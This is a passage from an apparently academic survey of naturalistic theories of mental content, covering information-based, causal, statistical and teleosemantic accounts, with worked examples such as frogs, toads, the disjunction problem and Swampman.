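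The xerox principle fails with any probability threshold below 1. Chater (1989), in *Information and Information Processing*, illustrates this with a row of dominoes, each very likely to knock over the next. Suppose the chance at each step is 99 per cent, and a theorist counts that as enough for information. If all the dominoes do fall, then by the xerox principle the fall of the first carries the information that the last one falls, however long the row. But in a row of a hundred, the last domino has only about a 37 per cent chance of falling once the first has fallen.

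A lower threshold also causes trouble when a signal bears on two facts. If the threshold were 0.9, a signal could raise the probability of each fact to 0.91 and so carry the information that each holds, but not the information that both do. Dretske adds that information is supposed to be what one needs in order to know something. If someone draws a ball at random from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, nobody can know that the ball is red just from knowing what is in the bag.

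Suppes, in *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske, calls the requirement a mistake, though not one fatal to the general plan. Chater points out that a theorist could choose a threshold for each situation, high enough to avoid the paradoxes there. But the theorist would then have to analyse the situation before determining what information a signal carries, whereas Dretske wanted a definition that applies everywhere.

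The other worry is that hardly anything in nature is certain. The spring in a fuel gauge could break, so it may seem that no reading makes it certain that there is petrol in the tank. Dretske replies that we always work out probabilities by taking certain stable conditions for granted, which he calls channel conditions. As long as the spring is sound, its possible failure does not count. He argues that if every logical possibility counted, no instrument would carry any information.

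This is a reasonable reply about gauges, but something has to determine which conditions belong to the background. Dretske admits that there is "a certain arbitrary or pragmatic element" here, and thinks our ordinary concept of knowledge contains the same element. Chater goes further, arguing that information is always relative to how one chooses to describe the possibilities at each end. That is a serious difficulty for a theory of content, because if the information a brain state carries depends on somebody's choice of description, it depends on a person who already has thoughts. Stampe had a similar problem in saying which conditions are the fidelity conditions.

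### Information without causation

The doorbell works through causes, but information and causation are different relations. If two people in different cities watch the same debate live on television, the picture on one screen carries information about the picture on the other because both show the same broadcast, yet neither screen affects the other. Causation can also occur without the corresponding information. When the employees are protecting Shirley and Herman loses, his losing causes them to write "Herman", but the note does not carry the information that he lost.

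The probabilities in Dretske's definition of information have to reflect laws and not just observed frequencies, because coincidence is not enough for information. If one man happens to dial a friend's number whenever a stranger across town dials somebody else's, Dretske says that the ringing of one phone carries no information about the other call, however often the two coincide. Similarly, a thermometer in one room carries no information about a second room that happens to be equally warm, because it would have given the same reading if the second room had been cold.

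Dretske returns to causes to explain how information produces a belief. He counts a belief as caused by information when the properties of a signal that carry the information are the ones that bring the belief about. Suppose a friend has agreed to knock three times, pause, and knock three times more. The loudness of the knocking may rattle the windows and frighten a fly, but its pattern carries the information that the friend has arrived, and the pattern causes the person inside to believe it.

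Unlike causation, information also has no direction. In Chater's example, an observer shouts "Hurrah!" just when a coin lands heads and "Oh no!" just when it lands tails. One can learn the result from the shout, or the shout from the result. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (Ay, 2020) warns that measures of information need not reflect causal flow. The standard measure of the information two things share has the same value in both directions, even if influence can run only one way. Ay explains that one can always use the ordinary rules of probability to calculate the probability of a cause given its effect, without describing any mechanism.

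Dretske's definition is not always symmetric, because smoke could carry the information that there is a fire even if some fires burn without smoke. But when two things depend perfectly on each other, as with the coin and the shout, each carries information about the other. In such cases, the symmetry objection to resemblance and Stampe's point about photocopies also apply to information. A theory based on information needs something more to explain why D represents the dog and not the other way round.

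### Digital form

A signal usually carries many pieces of information. One that carries the information that a figure is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle and not a circle. Dretske says that these further pieces are nested in the first. But the woman at the window may think that there is a dog on the lawn without thinking that there is a mammal there. To explain how a thought can have one content when the signal carries many pieces of information, Dretske distinguishes between digital and analog form, using both terms in his own sense.

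A signal carries the information that something is F in digital form if it carries no more specific information about that thing. Otherwise the information is in analog form. Dretske compares a picture of an apple with the statement that something is an apple. The picture cannot show that the thing is an apple without also showing its colour, its shape and perhaps the orange next to it. The statement leaves out these details. It does carry the information that the thing is a fruit, but this is nested in the information that it is an apple. Dretske identifies the content of a concept with the most specific information it carries, in which all the rest is nested.

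On this view, recognising something means discarding information. Someone who glances round a well-lit room may see all twenty-eight people in it but have no belief about their number. Her experience contains that information in analog form, but she has not extracted it. A computer that recognises the letter A has to discard the size, colour and tilt of each example and produce the same internal state for all of them. Dretske says that if it passed on everything it received, it would not have recognised anything.

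This works well for dogs and mammals, but less well for properties that go together by law. If by law every creature with a heart has kidneys and every creature with kidneys has a heart, each piece of information is nested in the other, so neither is more specific. But thinking of something as having a heart is different from thinking of it as having kidneys. Dretske accepts that information alone cannot draw such distinctions, and suggests looking at which properties of a signal a learner responds to. All water contains oxygen, but a child who has learned to recognise water will not respond in the same way to rust or air, which also contain oxygen. This test relies on some things containing oxygen without being water, so it cannot distinguish between properties that always occur together.

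### Truth without likeness

The definition implies that information cannot be false. If the probability that Herman lost is 1, then he lost. Dretske compares false information to a decoy duck, which is not a kind of duck. In *The Metaphysics of Information*, he uses a stopped clock to show that truth alone is not enough for information. The clock gives the right time twice a day, but nobody can learn the time from it. Beliefs, however, can be false, so a belief's content cannot simply be the information it carries when it occurs. Dretske's solution is that a type of state gets its content from the information it comes to carry while a person learns a concept. Later tokens of that type can then have the content without carrying the information.

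Likeness between signal and source plays no part in the definition. The name "Herman" does not resemble Herman, nor does a doorbell's sound resemble a finger on a button. The order of the signals does not have to match any order at the source either. If the employees swapped all eight names by a secret code, a note with "Herman" on it might carry the information that Barbara had lost, even if the boss had never heard of the code. The xerox principle, despite its name, requires each link to depend on the one before but not to copy it.

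Dretske said explicitly that a signal can carry information about its source without resembling it. Chater reports that he quoted the psychologist James Gibson's remark that light, sound and smell do not convey a copy of their source, since "the odor of cheese is not the cheese". Dretske did compare sensory experience to a photograph, but only because both carry a great deal of information at once. He wrote that he thought there was information about daisies inside the head, but not "daisy replicas".

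## Error, and which causes fix what a thought is about

The disjunction problem, named after the "or" in contents like "dog or fox", also affects theories other than the toy one on which a state means whatever causes it. Fodor argued that neither Stampe nor Dretske had solved it. Suppose a type of state means whatever it depends on by law. Dogs cause D, and foxes at dusk cause it just as lawfully. D therefore correlates better with "dog or fox at dusk" than with "dog", which leaves out the occurrences caused by foxes. If content follows the best correlation, D means "dog or fox at dusk" rather than "dog", and the woman who takes a fox for a dog has made no mistake.

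In this argument, foxes that could have caused D count as much as foxes that did. Dretske seems to have accepted this. Fodor reports Dretske's example of a planet with two watery liquids, where someone learns the concept of water from samples of only one. Dretske held that when this person believes something is water, the belief is that it is one liquid or the other.

A theorist can't simply rule out contents with an "or" in them, since some concepts really do have them. A parent, for example, is a mother or a father. The problem also arises without error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* point out that the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" may cause D, the mental symbol for dogs, in someone who makes no mistake. D doesn't mean "dog or question about Fido", so a causal theory has to say, without mentioning meaning, which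 causes fix content and which don't.

The converse problem is that many dogs never cause D in the woman, because they live in other towns or are asleep behind a hedge. In the chapter *Covariance II*, Cummins (1989) asks why the content of D should be dogs in general and not just the dogs that cause it. The natural reply is that any dog would cause D under the right conditions.

### Normal conditions

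A fair chance presumably includes good light, a short distance and a clear view. In these conditions foxes don't fool the woman. So perhaps D means whatever causes it in normal conditions, and can be false in other conditions. This applies Stampe's idea of fidelity conditions to a brain.

The theorist must then explain what makes conditions normal. Fodor compared a thermometer with a coin in someone's pocket. The height of a thermometer's column depends on both the air temperature and the vacuum in the tube. We treat the temperature as what the thermometer registers and the vacuum as a background condition because people make thermometers to measure temperature. The coin's width depends on the warmth of both the air and its owner's body. If either stays fixed, the width varies with the other, and nothing makes one the thing represented and the other the background. Similarly, when a dog is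 on the lawn, whether D occurs depends on the light, so one could equally say that D registers good light and that the dog is a background condition. Fodor concluded that we clearly understand normality only where something has a purpose, and for minds he looked to natural purposes, such as biological functions.

Even an agreed list of normal conditions would not solve the disjunction problem. Fodor points out that even if D means dog at noon, it doesn't follow that D means dog at dusk. If dim light lets foxes cause D, perhaps D means "dog or fox" at dusk. The theorist needs a reason to think that D keeps its noon content in bad light, and asking for one raises the same problem again. The proposal also makes it impossible to be wrong in normal conditions. If a good papier-mâché dog would fool the woman at noon, D means "dog or good papier-mâché dog". Fodor thought that every causal theory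 must include some circumstances in which a belief cannot be false, and he was willing to accept this.

Cummins also objects that a dog is sure to cause D only if the woman is paying attention and knows what dogs look like, and knowing is a state with content. One can avoid the word "know" by pointing to an example and saying that normal conditions are whatever held on Monday when the spaniel caused D. Cummins compares this to explaining caloric, the fluid people once thought was heat, as whatever increases in a pan of water on a lit stove. That description identifies caloric but does not explain what it is.

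None of this involves a likeness between D and dogs. The light makes a difference because foxes look like dogs in poor light, but that likeness is between two kinds of animal.

### Lessons and what they leave open

Dretske instead relied on the period when a person learns a concept. Suppose when the woman was a child, her father pointed out dogs in good light and corrected her when she called a cat a dog, until D occurred only when a dog was there.

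Fodor objects that there is no moment at which people stop learning a concept and start using it in earnest. Cummins adds that people seem to learn to recognise things without ever becoming perfect at it, so if only perfect learning counts, there may be no learning. The proposal also leaves out any innate representations.

Fodor's main objection would stand even if the lessons had a clear end and the child made no errors. Suppose she met no foxes during the lessons. If a fox had crossed the lawn at dusk on the last day, it would have caused D, just as one did later. So at the end of the lessons D already depended on dogs or foxes at dusk. Dretske can't dismiss this on the grounds that no fox came, because he let the second watery liquid count even though the learner had never encountered it.

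Fodor considers the reply that the father would have corrected her if a fox had come. That correction would distinguish foxes from dogs, but only because the father meant to teach her about dogs, and his thoughts about dogs need explaining too. The world can also correct a learner, as when the fox runs off instead of coming when she calls it. But then success and failure help fix the content, as they do in theories based on biological function. In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner argues that all theories that ground content in an agent's past face a persistent tension between giving states determinate contents and allowing them to misrepresent. He proposes a forward-looking theory instead.

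Wu (2026) criticises an earlier step in Dretske's account. In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu asks how a physical system first comes to have representations, a question prompted by large language models. Wu argues that Dretske's learning period can't answer it, because a learner must already have the right sort of causal and functional organisation before it can acquire the function of responding to an indicator, and that organisation is part of what needs explaining. Wu separates this question from what determines a representation's content, so the argument, even if it is right, does not show that D means "dog or fox". It also identifies a circle less clearly than Fodor's point about the teacher does. Dretske could describe the organisation in purely physical terms, for example as connections between cells that grow stronger with use, and Wu would have to show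 that this description already assumes representation.

### Which link depends on which

Fodor's own solution, which he first published in *Psychosemantics* (1987), compares the causal links with one another. If dogs did not cause D, foxes would not cause it either, because foxes cause D only by being mistaken for dogs. But if foxes stopped causing D, perhaps because the woman learned to tell them apart, dogs would still cause it. The link from foxes depends on the link from dogs, and not the other way round. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the theory, D means dog if:

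1. it is a law that dogs cause D;
2. anything else that actually causes D does so only because dogs do, while dogs do not depend on it in the same way;
3. this dependence holds at a single time and is not just a matter of history.

The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's experiments. A bell comes to make a dog salivate only because food already did, but salivation doesn't mean food. The bell's effect depends on the food's because of how the dog learned the response. Fodor offered the conditions as sufficient for meaning but not necessary, so he could allow that other states get their content in other ways.

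The theory gives the right result for Fido, who causes D only because dogs do. It also handles the disjunction "dog or fox". If dogs stopped causing D, things that are dogs or foxes would stop causing it too, but dogs could still cause D if foxes did not.

Cummins doubts that the links depend on each other in this way. His example uses mice and shrews, but the same argument applies to dogs and foxes. A dog causes D by looking doggy, and so does a fox at dusk, so any of three links might fail.

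| Link that fails | Do dogs still cause D? | Do foxes still cause D? |
|---|---|---|
| From the doggy look to D | No | No |
| From dogs to the doggy look | No | Yes |
| From foxes to the doggy look | Yes | No |

Fodor needs dogs to stop causing D because the first link fails, and foxes to stop because the third fails. But dogs would also stop causing D if the second link failed, say because a disease disfigured them all, and foxes would still cause it. If we supposed instead that foxes stop because the first link fails and dogs because the second does, the theory would make D mean fox. Cummins admits that a defender could simply specify which failures to consider, and that he has no decisive reply, but he doubts that the result would explain anything. His doubt seems fair, because the only obvious reason to specify Fodor's pair of failures is that it makes D mean dog.

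Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa raised a different objection in 1994, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A surgeon could make D occur with a microelectrode whether or not dogs could cause it, so the electrode's link to D doesn't depend on the link from dogs, and the second condition fails. Since a surgeon could probably trigger almost any brain state this way, the theory might apply to hardly any. Fodor can reply that the condition covers only what actually causes D, and nobody has put an electrode in the woman's head. But if somebody did, the theory could no longer explain why D means dog for her, although she would presumably still think about dogs.

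Perfect look-alikes also cause trouble for Fodor's conditions. People once called both jadeite and nephrite "jade" and could not tell the two minerals apart. If both cause a state J, anything that stopped one from causing J would also stop the other. Neither link is more basic, so J can't mean either mineral. J can't mean jade either, though that would be the natural answer, because the link from jade to J would also fail if either of the other two links did, and so this dependence runs both ways too. Fodor's conditions therefore give J no content at all.

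In another of Cummins's examples, the children of a tribe learn to catch mice for a potion by practising on shrews, and nobody has seen a mouse for generations. Shrews cause a child's inner state only because the tribe wants mice, and mice would cause it only because she practised on shrews. Cummins holds that the state still means mouse, so asymmetric dependence isn't what gives it that meaning. However, the meaning seems to come from what the tribe wants, and a naturalist would have to explain those wants as well.

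Several critics have charged Fodor with circularity. D is a pattern of neural firing that all sorts of things might cause, so he needs to explain why foxes cause it only because dogs do. The easiest answer is that D means dog and the woman takes the fox for a dog, but this uses the meaning to explain the dependence, when the dependence was supposed to explain the meaning. One can avoid the circle by saying that foxes and dogs produce the same look, which causes D. But then Cummins's three links apply, and the dependence isn't clearly asymmetric. The question about Fido is even harder to explain without appealing to meaning, since it causes D only in someone who understands it.

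The resemblance of foxes to dogs explains why the two links are connected in Fodor's examples, but his conditions do not require D to resemble anything.

### Counting encounters

Statistical theories use probabilities to choose among the causes of a state. Suppose that 20 per cent of the things the woman encounters are dogs, 5 per cent are foxes and 75 per cent are something else. D occurs with a probability of 0.9 when she meets a dog, 0.3 when she meets a fox and 0.02 otherwise. Its overall probability is

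P(D) = (0.20 × 0.9) + (0.05 × 0.3) + (0.75 × 0.02) = 0.21.

One can then compare the candidates for D's content by how probable each is once D has occurred, or by how much more probable D is, in bits, when the candidate is present than it is overall.

| Candidate *x* | P(*x*) | P(D given *x*) | P(*x* given D) | log₂[P(D given *x*) / P(D)] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 2.10 |
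| Fox | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.51 |
| Dog or fox | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 1.89 |

"Dog or fox" scores higher than "dog" on the measure P(*x* given D). It can never score lower, whatever numbers we choose, because its probability is the probability of a dog plus the probability of a fox. "Dog" scores higher on the measure in the last column. That doesn't depend on these particular numbers either, because the 0.78 for "dog or fox" is an average of 0.9 and 0.3, weighted by how common the two animals are, and an average can't be higher than the highest number in it.

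Dan Lloyd's theory, from *Simple Minds* (1989), says that a signal represents the single event that is most probable given the signal, a measure that favours disjunctions. Aizawa (1994), in *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation*, describes Lloyd's imaginary device Squint, which has two light detectors aimed at overlapping regions. An inner signal occurs only when both detectors respond, and it makes Squint move forward. On Lloyd's theory, the signal represents a light where the regions overlap, so it is false when two separate lights, one in each region but outside the overlap, set off the detectors. Aizawa notes that Lloyd could not get this result from the probabilities alone. He gets it by allowing only natural events as contents and excluding arbitrary combinations, such as giving birth and withdrawing $10,000 from a bank.

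Lloyd also requires that a representation have several input channels and that it be able to cause behaviour or another representation. In Aizawa's counterexample, one domino knocks over two others, which must both fall to topple a fourth, and the fourth starts a chain that switches on a motor. This arrangement meets all of Lloyd's conditions, but the fourth domino's fall seems to mean the first domino's fall only in the way that smoke means fire.

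Lloyd's measure also depends on how common things are. Suppose the woman moves to a place where 60 per cent of what she meets are foxes and 2 per cent are dogs, and she can tell them apart as well as before. Given D, the probability of a fox is now about 0.88 and the probability of a dog is about 0.09. By Lloyd's rule, D would now mean fox, although only her surroundings have changed.

Robert Rupert's best test theory (1999) avoids this by using P(D given *x*). The theory covers only terms for natural kinds, such as species and chemical substances, and holds that a term refers to the kind whose members cause it most efficiently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a creature in which K1 triggers a certain state in 4 encounters out of 6, K2 in 3 out of 3, and K3 in 1 out of 4. The state means K2, even though K1 has triggered it more times. Likewise, D would mean dog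 in the place full of foxes, because foxes trigger it only 30 per cent of the time.

Rupert counts only actual encounters, so electrodes that nobody has implanted do not matter. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the question "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" might trigger a child's thought of pigs more dependably than pigs do, in which case his theory would make the thought about the question. The theory also has trouble with small numbers. If the woman meets only one fox in her life and mistakes it for a dog, foxes have triggered her dog thought every time and dogs only 90 per cent of the time, so the thought would be about foxes. And if she happens to recognise jadeite slightly more often than nephrite, J means jadeite.

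Usher (2001), in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content*, proposes that a concept represents the class of things most likely to have caused it, rather than whatever caused it on a given occasion. He measures this by mutual information, although the wording suggests P(*x* given D). His first condition, as Artiga and Sebastián (2020) give it in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, is that the state carries more mutual information about its object than about anything else. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, take Usher's quantity to be the one in the last column of the table, so D means dog. They also show that this quantity always ranks the candidates in the same order as P(D given *x*), since P(D) is the same for all of them. In *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, Usher argues that statistical relations of this sort can explain misrepresentation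 without biological functions.

Information theorists normally use "mutual information" to mean an average over all the combinations of D occurring or not and the animal being there or not. With the numbers in the table, this average is 0.46 bits for "dog" and 0.45 for "dog or fox". If foxes caused D 60 per cent of the time instead of 30, it would be 0.43 for "dog" and 0.50 for "dog or fox", so the disjunction would score higher. Roche and Sober also consider how far D raises a candidate's probability, measured by subtraction. The disjunction scores higher on this measure even in the original example, where D raises the probability of a dog by 0.66 and that of "dog or fox" by 0.68. All these measures are reasonable ways to compare a state with its causes. A theorist who picks one because it makes D mean dog has assumed the answer, so the choice needs independent support.

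Rupert's and Usher's measure also has the weakness of favouring narrow classes. Suppose half the dogs the woman meets are in good light, where they cause D 98 per cent of the time, and half in poor light, where they cause it 82 per cent of the time. The average is still 90 per cent, but "dog in good light" scores 2.22 bits, more than "dog". The argument about averages that ruled out "dog or fox" now rules out "dog" as well. Rupert can reply that dogs in good light are not a natural kind, but the probabilities do not determine what counts as a kind, just as they did not determine what counts as one of Lloyd's natural events. Roche and Sober tested eight theories that use only probabilities and causes, along with 240 combinations of them. Some could avoid the disjunction, but none of those could also select the dog over a nearer cause, such as the pattern on the retina.

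None of these statistical theories depends on what D is like. If a surgeon replaced D with a different pattern of firing that occurred just as often with dogs, foxes and everything else, the numbers in the table would not change. Similarity does affect what causes D, since foxes cause it more often than teapots do because they look more like dogs. Rupert's restriction to natural kinds may also bring in similarity, if dogs form a kind partly because they resemble one another. But these are similarities among the things the woman might think about, and neither requires D to resemble a dog.

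## Biological function as the basis of content

Fodor thought that conditions count as normal only where something has a purpose. Biology seems to supply purposes that don't depend on anyone's intentions. For example, a heart that stops beating has failed to do what hearts are for, although nobody designed it. Teleosemantic theories base content on such purposes, so what D is about depends on the function of D, or on the functions of the mechanisms that produce and use it. Error is possible because things do not always perform their functions.

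Most of these theories define a part's function by its history. Suppose a tube in some early animal began to contract, which moved the animal's blood. Animals with such tubes left more offspring, which inherited them, until the whole population had them. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, so pumping is their function. Earlier hearts also thumped, but the thumping did not help their owners survive, so it is only a side effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a definition that the philosopher Karen Neander proposed in 1991. Roughly, a part's function is whatever earlier parts of its type did that helped the animal's ancestors reproduce and led natural selection to preserve the type.

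A part can therefore have a function that it cannot perform. A damaged pineal gland that no longer secretes the hormone melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because that is what earlier glands did. If its function depended only on what it can do now, the damaged gland would not be malfunctioning. Parts can also lose functions. Penguins' flippers descend from wings that were once used for flight, so some theorists count only recent selection.

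Not every history of this kind produces a function. Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that a thing's function is any result of its being there that also explains why it is there. But if a man grips a live electric pole and the current stops him from letting go, his grip persists because it lets the current through, yet that is not what the grip is for. Wright later required the result to be beneficial, and others require a process of selection. Learning can be such a process, since an animal may try several responses and keep the one that brings a reward. This matters for D because the woman acquired it as a child.

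Appealing to a state's function, and not only to the information it carries, lets a theory account for misrepresentation. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares two people, one of whom wears prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. Both people's inner states carry the same amount of information about where things are, but the wearer reaches left for an object on the right. If those states have the function of guiding the hand to objects, we can say that the wearer's states misrepresent where the object is. However, a heart also has a function, and a failing heart is not false, so a theorist still has to explain which functions give a state content.

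### Recruited indicators

In the 1980s Dretske added functions to his theory of information. A state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, and it can acquire that function through learning. Suppose that when the woman was small, D occurred while a dog was near, and she happened to hold out her hand. The dog licked it, which she liked, so the connection between D and the movement grew stronger. In Dretske's terms, learning recruited D to control the movement because of what D indicated. When a fox causes D years later, D fails to perform its function of indicating a dog.

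This improves on Dretske's earlier appeal to a learning period. Fodor had objected that a fox at dusk would have caused D even during the lessons. But a fox that never came played no part in the child's rewards, so it does not help to explain why D came to control her hand. A difficulty remains because D can be recruited for indicating dogs only if it did indicate them, and Dretske's strict notion of indication requires that D guarantee a dog in the conditions of learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Fodor's doubt that learners often meet this standard, given the mistakes they make later. Dretske can count the absence of foxes among his channel conditions, but he must then explain what determines those conditions, which was already a problem for his account.

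Dretske himself raised a different problem, about certain marine bacteria that need to avoid oxygen. They contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which respond to the earth's magnetic field and steer them down into the oxygen-free sediment. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria follow it upwards and die. Dretske was looking for "nature's way of making a mistake", and this seems to be an example. If the magnets have the function of indicating where there is no oxygen, they misrepresented. But if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they worked perfectly and the bacteria were unlucky. Past selection fits both descriptions, because earlier bacteria reached the sediment by following the field.

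Dretske first responded by requiring that a creature be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing. This requirement was meant to separate distant objects from nearer signs of them, but it seems to rule out inborn perception. By 1988 he had apparently dropped it as a general condition on content, though he still held that only learning produces the kind of content that explains behaviour.

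### What frogs and toads respond to

Philosophers have argued more about frogs than about bacteria, partly because biologists have recorded from the frog's visual system. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) moved objects in front of a frog's eye and recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve. The fibres fell into four main groups, which responded to sharp edges, to small dark objects with curved outlines, to moving edges and to dimming. A frog will starve among food that does not move, but it leaps at anything that is the size of an insect or worm and moves like one.

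The group that responded to small dark objects interested Lettvin and colleagues most. These fibres fired when an object up to about 3 degrees wide crossed their part of the visual field (the full moon is about half a degree wide). If that part was 7 degrees wide, a dark square of 8 degrees had no effect when it entered edge first, but produced a good response when a corner led. The fibres did not respond when the researchers waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the eye. They fired when a fly-sized object moved across the photograph, but not when the object was fixed to the photograph and moved with it. Changing the brightness of the light made little difference. The researchers were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

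How a common toad responds to an object depends on the object's shape relative to its direction of movement. Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim (1978), in *Question of Prey Feature Detectors*, placed a black square with sides of 2.5 millimetres 7 centimetres from the toad's eye. They stretched it to 2, 4, 8 or 10 times its length, either along its path, like a crawling worm, or across it. As the shape circled a toad, they counted how often per minute the toad turned towards it. The 20 toads preferred the lengthwise bars, and the longer a crosswise bar was, the less often they turned. The researchers then correlated these counts with the firing of cells in immobilised toads, where a correlation of 1 would mean that firing and turning changed in step as the bar grew.

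| Type of cell | Cells recorded | Correlation, lengthwise bars | Correlation, crosswise bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2 (retina) | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| R3 (retina) | 10 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| R4 (retina) | 10 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| TH3 (thalamus and pretectum) | 21 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| T5(1) (optic tectum) | 20 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| T5(2) (optic tectum) | 18 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The T5(2) cells, in the main visual area of the toad's midbrain, matched the behaviour best. Each correlation rests on only five lengths of bar, so the difference between 0.8 and 0.9 is weak evidence by itself. Stronger evidence comes from the experiments described in Ewert's *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads*. In freely moving toads, the firing of a T5(2) cell rose sharply just before the toad turned towards a lengthwise bar. A crosswise bar produced one or two impulses, and the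 toad stayed still. After damage to a region that normally inhibits these cells, neither the cells nor the toads distinguished the two kinds of bar. Electrical stimulation of the layer that contains the cells made toads begin prey-catching movements when no prey was present.

So these cells respond to certain moving shapes and help to drive the toad's attack. None of them fired only for worm-like bars, and Ewert thinks "prey detector" is a better name than "worm detector". That name does not show that their firing means *prey* in the sense of something edible, because he defines prey by which shapes toads try to catch.

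### Fly, food, or small dark moving thing

Suppose a frog snaps at a pellet on a thread, and then at a moth. Whether either snap is a mistake depends on what the frog's inner signal means.

| Content of the signal | Snapping at a pellet | Snapping at a moth |
|---|---|---|
| There is a fly | Error | Error |
| There is food | Error | No error |
| There is a small, dark, moving thing | No error | No error |

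Fodor argued that natural selection cannot determine which of these contents is correct. In a pond where all the flies are small, dark, moving things and nothing else is, snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things would have helped frogs equally, so either could describe what the mechanism is for. Dretske's theory has the same problem here as with the bacteria. Learning does not help either, at least for toads, since Ewert reports that after metamorphosis they can tell the two kinds of bar apart without any experience of catching prey.

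Millikan's theory explains a signal's content by how the signal is used. One mechanism produces the signal and another, called its consumer, responds to it. In one of her examples, a beaver slaps the water with its tail and the beavers nearby dive. Diving has helped beavers only when there was danger, so the splash means danger there and then, even if many splashes are false alarms. In general, a signal's content is the condition that must hold for its consumer to perform its function in the way that explains why such consumers have survived. Millikan also requires signals to correspond systematically to the conditions they represent. In a frog, the consumer is the mechanism that flicks out the tongue, and its function is to feed the frog. In the past it did this only when there was food in front of the frog, whether or not the food was a fly, so the signal means *food* rather than *fly*.

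Millikan's theory does not require the signal to occur only with food. But a successful snap required more than food. The air had to contain oxygen, and the fly had to be free of fatal infection. A defender can exclude oxygen from the signal's content because oxygen is there whether or not the signal occurs. The absence of infection is harder to exclude. Millikan replies that the signal could mean *uninfected food* only if the frog's visual system received something that carried information about infection, which it does not. But if most flies are healthy, a small moving shadow is almost as good a sign of uninfected food as of food, so it is not obvious that this reply excludes *uninfected food* while allowing *food*.

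Paul Pietroski's imaginary creatures, the kimu, raise a more serious objection. A mutation gives them an inner state that occurs when they see red. They enjoy it, so each morning they climb the nearest hill to look at the sunrise or at red flowers. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, which is the only reason the mutation spreads. Millikan accepts that, on her theory, the state means that there are no snorf about. Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. *Red* seems the better content for predicting where a kimu will go.

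Neander's theory gives that result because it bases content on the mechanism that produces a signal, not the one that uses it. She holds that a mechanism can have the function of responding to one thing by doing another, as a gland may have the function of producing melatonin when the light dims. A perceptual state then represents whatever the sensory system has the function of responding to by producing that state. The frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement. It does not respond to nutritional value as such or to whether an animal is a fly, and nor did the visual systems of earlier frogs. Selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no frog had, so the signal means *small, dark, moving thing*.

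On this view, a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet sees it correctly, even though it gets no food. The view allows for some error, though some critics think too little. When a frog with a damaged thalamus tries to catch an experimenter's hand or its own limbs, its signal is false.

Martinez, in a review of Neander's book *A Mark of the Mental*, doubts that causes are as definite as Neander needs them to be. In some contexts it is reasonable to say that the toad's visual system responds to bugs by responding to how they look. Lettvin and colleagues wrote of "a system for detecting an accessible bug". If both descriptions are true, the theory does not settle whether the content is *bug* or *small, dark, moving thing*. Neander can answer that something with the right look would produce the signal even if it were not a bug, while a bug without that look would not.

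Other philosophers have proposed that the signal means *small, dark, moving frog food*, or that it has no single exact content. Shea thinks that philosophers have relied too much on intuitions about the frog's cells, and recommends asking which contents a successful explanation needs. Both leading candidates have some claim by that test, because the object's appearance explains what a frog will snap at next, and the fact that it is food explains why snapping has kept frogs alive.

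The choice matters more for thoughts like D. A good papier-mâché dog looks just like a dog, but the woman would say she had been wrong about it, so D cannot simply mean *thing that looks like a dog*. Neander avoids this problem by limiting her theory to perception. Millikan's theory can deal with it directly, provided something in the woman's past success with D depended on real dogs.

### Swampman

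In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, turning its particles into an exact physical duplicate of him. This Swampman would walk out of the swamp, greet Davidson's friends and seem to talk philosophy. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so if functions come from history, nothing in him has a function. The usual teleosemantic theories then imply that none of his inner states is about anything, which many people find very hard to believe.

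Some defenders reply that the intuition is a mistake. Neander suggests that we are used to finding a history of selection behind anything as intricate as an eye, so we assume one here. She and Millikan also compare content with water. People in 1700 could imagine water that was not H₂O, but such water is impossible because water is H₂O. Similarly, if content is a matter of history, a Swampman who thinks is impossible, however easily we imagine him. But chemists had independent evidence that water is H₂O, so this reply is only as strong as the independent case for teleosemantics.

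David Papineau is willing to grant that Swampman would have thoughts. He takes teleosemantics to describe what thoughts are in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen, as a chemist describes actual water. But teleosemantics was meant to explain what having a thought consists in, and that cannot be history if a being with no history could have thoughts.

Other theorists do without the history. On Bence Nanay's account, a part has the function of doing whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness, so Swampman's eyes would have functions from the start. Jesse Prinz appealed to what would cause a concept in nearby possible situations, and in those respects Swampman is just like Davidson. But Prinz also required that a concept's object be what first caused the concept. Artiga (2012) points out in *Prinz's Theory of Conceptual Content* that this brings the problem back, since nothing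 has caused any of Swampman's concepts.

Shea still bases functions on history but requires much less of it. In his theory, functions can come from natural selection, from learning, or from an effect's past contribution to the individual's own survival. Landau and Keren (2026) explain in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that Swampman therefore has no settled contents at first, but acquires them as he deals with his surroundings and some of his ways of acting prove stable and successful. They add that large language models have not evolved either, so it would be hard to explain how they could represent anything on a theory that allowed only evolutionary functions.

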